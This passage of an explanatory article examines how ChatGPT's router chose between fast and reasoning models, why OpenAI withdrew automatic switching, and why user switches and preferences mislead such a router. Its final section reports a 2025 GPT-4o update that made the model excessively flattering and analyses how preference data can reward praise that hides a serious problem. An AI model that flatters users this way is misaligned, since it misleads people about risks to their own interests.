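It is less clear whether a reply that says only "that's wrong" affected the router's choice of model. OpenAI did not list complaints among the router's inputs, though a complaint might have made the conversation look more complex.

The data on when users switched models was probably unrepresentative too. At launch, OpenAI described choosing the reasoning model from the menu as an option for paid users. If most switches came from paid users, the router learned how to serve free users partly from people whose questions may differ from theirs.

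It is hard to say how well the router worked. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) lists the router's architecture and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's launch post gave many scores for the models but none for the router's choices. Outsiders therefore could not compare those choices with random ones, a comparison the Cisco researchers did make for their own trigger.

### Complaints at launch

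OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised even free users the equivalent of Ph.D.-level intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that users were soon posting examples of simple mistakes in maths and geography. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router, and that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

The router could plausibly have caused the mistakes. OpenAI had run its evaluations at high reasoning settings, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, while the fast model answered most questions. A user could therefore read about the reasoning model's scores and get an answer from the fast model. But the mistakes alone don't show that the router chose badly, because the reasoning model might have made some of them too.

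Other users wanted their old models back, especially GPT-4o. Altman acknowledged some early glitches, restored older models and promised more access to reasoning. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o returned as a default option for all paying users, and that a new setting, on by default, also gave them GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. According to Altman's figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users who used them rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These are shares of users, not questions, and they don't show whether the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it. They do suggest that few people, particularly on the free plan, had been choosing a reasoning model themselves.

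### Why OpenAI withdrew it for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. Their questions now went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI as saying it made the change "to maximize choice". This explanation is weak, because OpenAI could have let people choose and kept automatic switching as an option.

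The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's reporting, gives two other reasons: reasoning models cost more to run, and their slow answers had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

A delay can make escalation a bad choice even when the stronger model is more likely to be right. If p is the fast model's chance of being right and q is the reasoning model's, escalation is worthwhile when

value of a right answer × (q − p) > extra price + cost of waiting

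In the earlier example, where a right answer was worth 10 cents, escalation made sense when the first model had less than a 65% chance of being right. If the user would pay 3 cents to avoid the extra wait, that threshold falls to 35%. A router that doesn't account for the wait would still escalate every question where the first model's chance is between 35% and 65%, and each of those escalations would leave the user worse off.

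However, daily use is a poor way to find the right threshold. Users notice every delay, but they notice better accuracy only if they can tell that the faster answer would have been wrong. A product tuned to daily use will probably give too much weight to speed.

Users' preference for speed also affected people who had chosen a reasoning model. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Light and Standard settings on 10 January 2026 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". It also accidentally reduced thinking time at the Extended setting, which it did not fully restore until 4 February.

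### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

OpenAI later gave most paying users control as well. In March 2026, it moved automatic switching into a configuration menu and offered a choice of Instant, Thinking and Pro. In August, Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider to set how much the model thinks, and free users got a Think button. On 14 September, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Plus and Pro.

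The table describes ChatGPT as it was in November and early December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and two of its pages for organisations, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | How users ask for more thought | Does ChatGPT add it automatically to hard questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think button | No |
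| Plus and Pro | Choice of thinking level | No |
| Business | Choice of thinking level | Yes, if a setting called Higher intelligence is on |
| Enterprise and Edu | Choice of thinking level | Only in workspaces set up for medical routing |

Most of these choices no longer escalate to a stronger model. The Think button gives free users more reasoning from the same small model, Luna. Paying users who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, only at the Pro level. OpenAI said at the GPT-5 launch that it planned to combine fast answers and reasoning in a single model.

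In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level either. A user who gets a bad answer and wants the model to think more has to move the slider.

Manual control requires people to recognise a hard question before they see an answer. Before the router existed, under 1% of free users used reasoning models, and The Decoder argues in its coverage of the August 2026 update that users largely ignored the earlier model switcher. Many questions that would benefit from more thought are therefore probably getting quick answers again.

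GPT-6 may make automatic reasoning easier to bring back, because it can begin answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. This shortens the wait, but a user who stops reading early could miss a correction.

OpenAI has kept automatic switching for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this system in a September 2025 statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could send individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The subject triggered the switch, so the system didn't need evidence that the first model had answered badly or that the user was unhappy. This makes sense where a bad answer could do serious harm, because a complaint would come too late to prevent it.

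### What a change of model reveals

Switching shows that a user wanted something different, but not why. The user may have found a mistake, or may have thought the answer too short, too slow or unpleasant in tone.

Speed and tone mattered to ChatGPT's users. According to TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers*, OpenAI added a control for thinking time after users said that GPT-5 Thinking took too long. Leaving the reasoning model for that reason doesn't show that the fast model's answer is good enough, and going back to GPT-4o for its tone doesn't show that GPT-5's answer was wrong.

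Usage limits make the signal even harder to interpret. At launch, a smaller version of each model took over when users reached their limit. A user who then changed models might have been reacting to the smaller version, so OpenAI would need to record which model had answered.

Errors that users don't notice would mislead even a router that learned only from dissatisfied users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fast model answers 1,000 questions about spreadsheet formulas and 1,000 about tenancy law, and gets 10% of each wrong. A broken formula usually produces an error message, so users switch models after 60% of the wrong formulas. Few tenants can tell that legal advice is wrong, so they switch after only 5% of the wrong answers. In both subjects, users also switch after 2% of the right answers, because of the length or tone.

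| | Spreadsheet formulas | Tenancy law |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Switches after a wrong answer | 60 | 5 |
| Switches after a right answer | 18 | 18 |
| Total switches | 78 | 23 |
| Share of switches that follow an error | 77% | 22% |

A router trained on these switches would treat questions about formulas as more than three times as likely as legal questions to need the reasoning model, although the fast model is equally unreliable on both. It would leave most of the legal questions with the fast model, even though users are least likely to catch its mistakes on those.

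Measured correctness could fix this, but only if OpenAI measures it on subjects like tenancy law. The company has not explained how it measures correctness. Answers in maths and code are the easiest to mark automatically and among the easiest for users to check, so measured correctness and user behaviour may well miss the same errors.

Preferences between answers could be more informative than users switching models if OpenAI collects them by showing users both models' answers to the same question. This would test whether the reasoning model did better, which a complaint about the fast model's answer can't show. The comparison would still reflect only differences that users can see, and it would leave out the reasoning model's delay unless its answer appeared as slowly as it normally does.

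Some changes to ChatGPT have made a switch easier to interpret. The retry menu lets users regenerate an answer with a Thinking or Pro model, which links the request for more thought to a particular answer. OpenAI also said in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that it wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, not like a different model with its own tone. If it has succeeded, a user who moves the effort slider up is less likely to be looking for a friendlier reply. OpenAI has not said whether it uses these retries or slider changes for training.

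### When users approve of a bad answer

Problems are harder to notice when users like an answer that is bad for them than when they are dissatisfied, because dissatisfaction may prompt someone to look at the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. The company quickly withdrew the update, then developed tests for this behaviour and trained its models on examples that would normally lead them to agree too readily. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%.

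OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can also reduce user satisfaction. This is a problem for any router that learns from user preferences. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan that will run out of money in its fourth month. The fast model praises the plan, while the reasoning model points out the shortfall. If the user prefers the praise, the router wrongly learns that the fast model is good enough for this kind of question. It would learn the same thing if the reasoning model answered first and the user then switched to the fast one.

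More data of this kind would not help, because many users would make the same choice. It seems safer to check first whether each answer is accurate and mentions any serious problem, and to use preferences only to choose between answers that pass. Preferences are good evidence about tone, length and format, which the user can judge best. For the business plan, the fast model's answer would fail the check even if the user liked it, so the router would learn to send such questions to the reasoning model.
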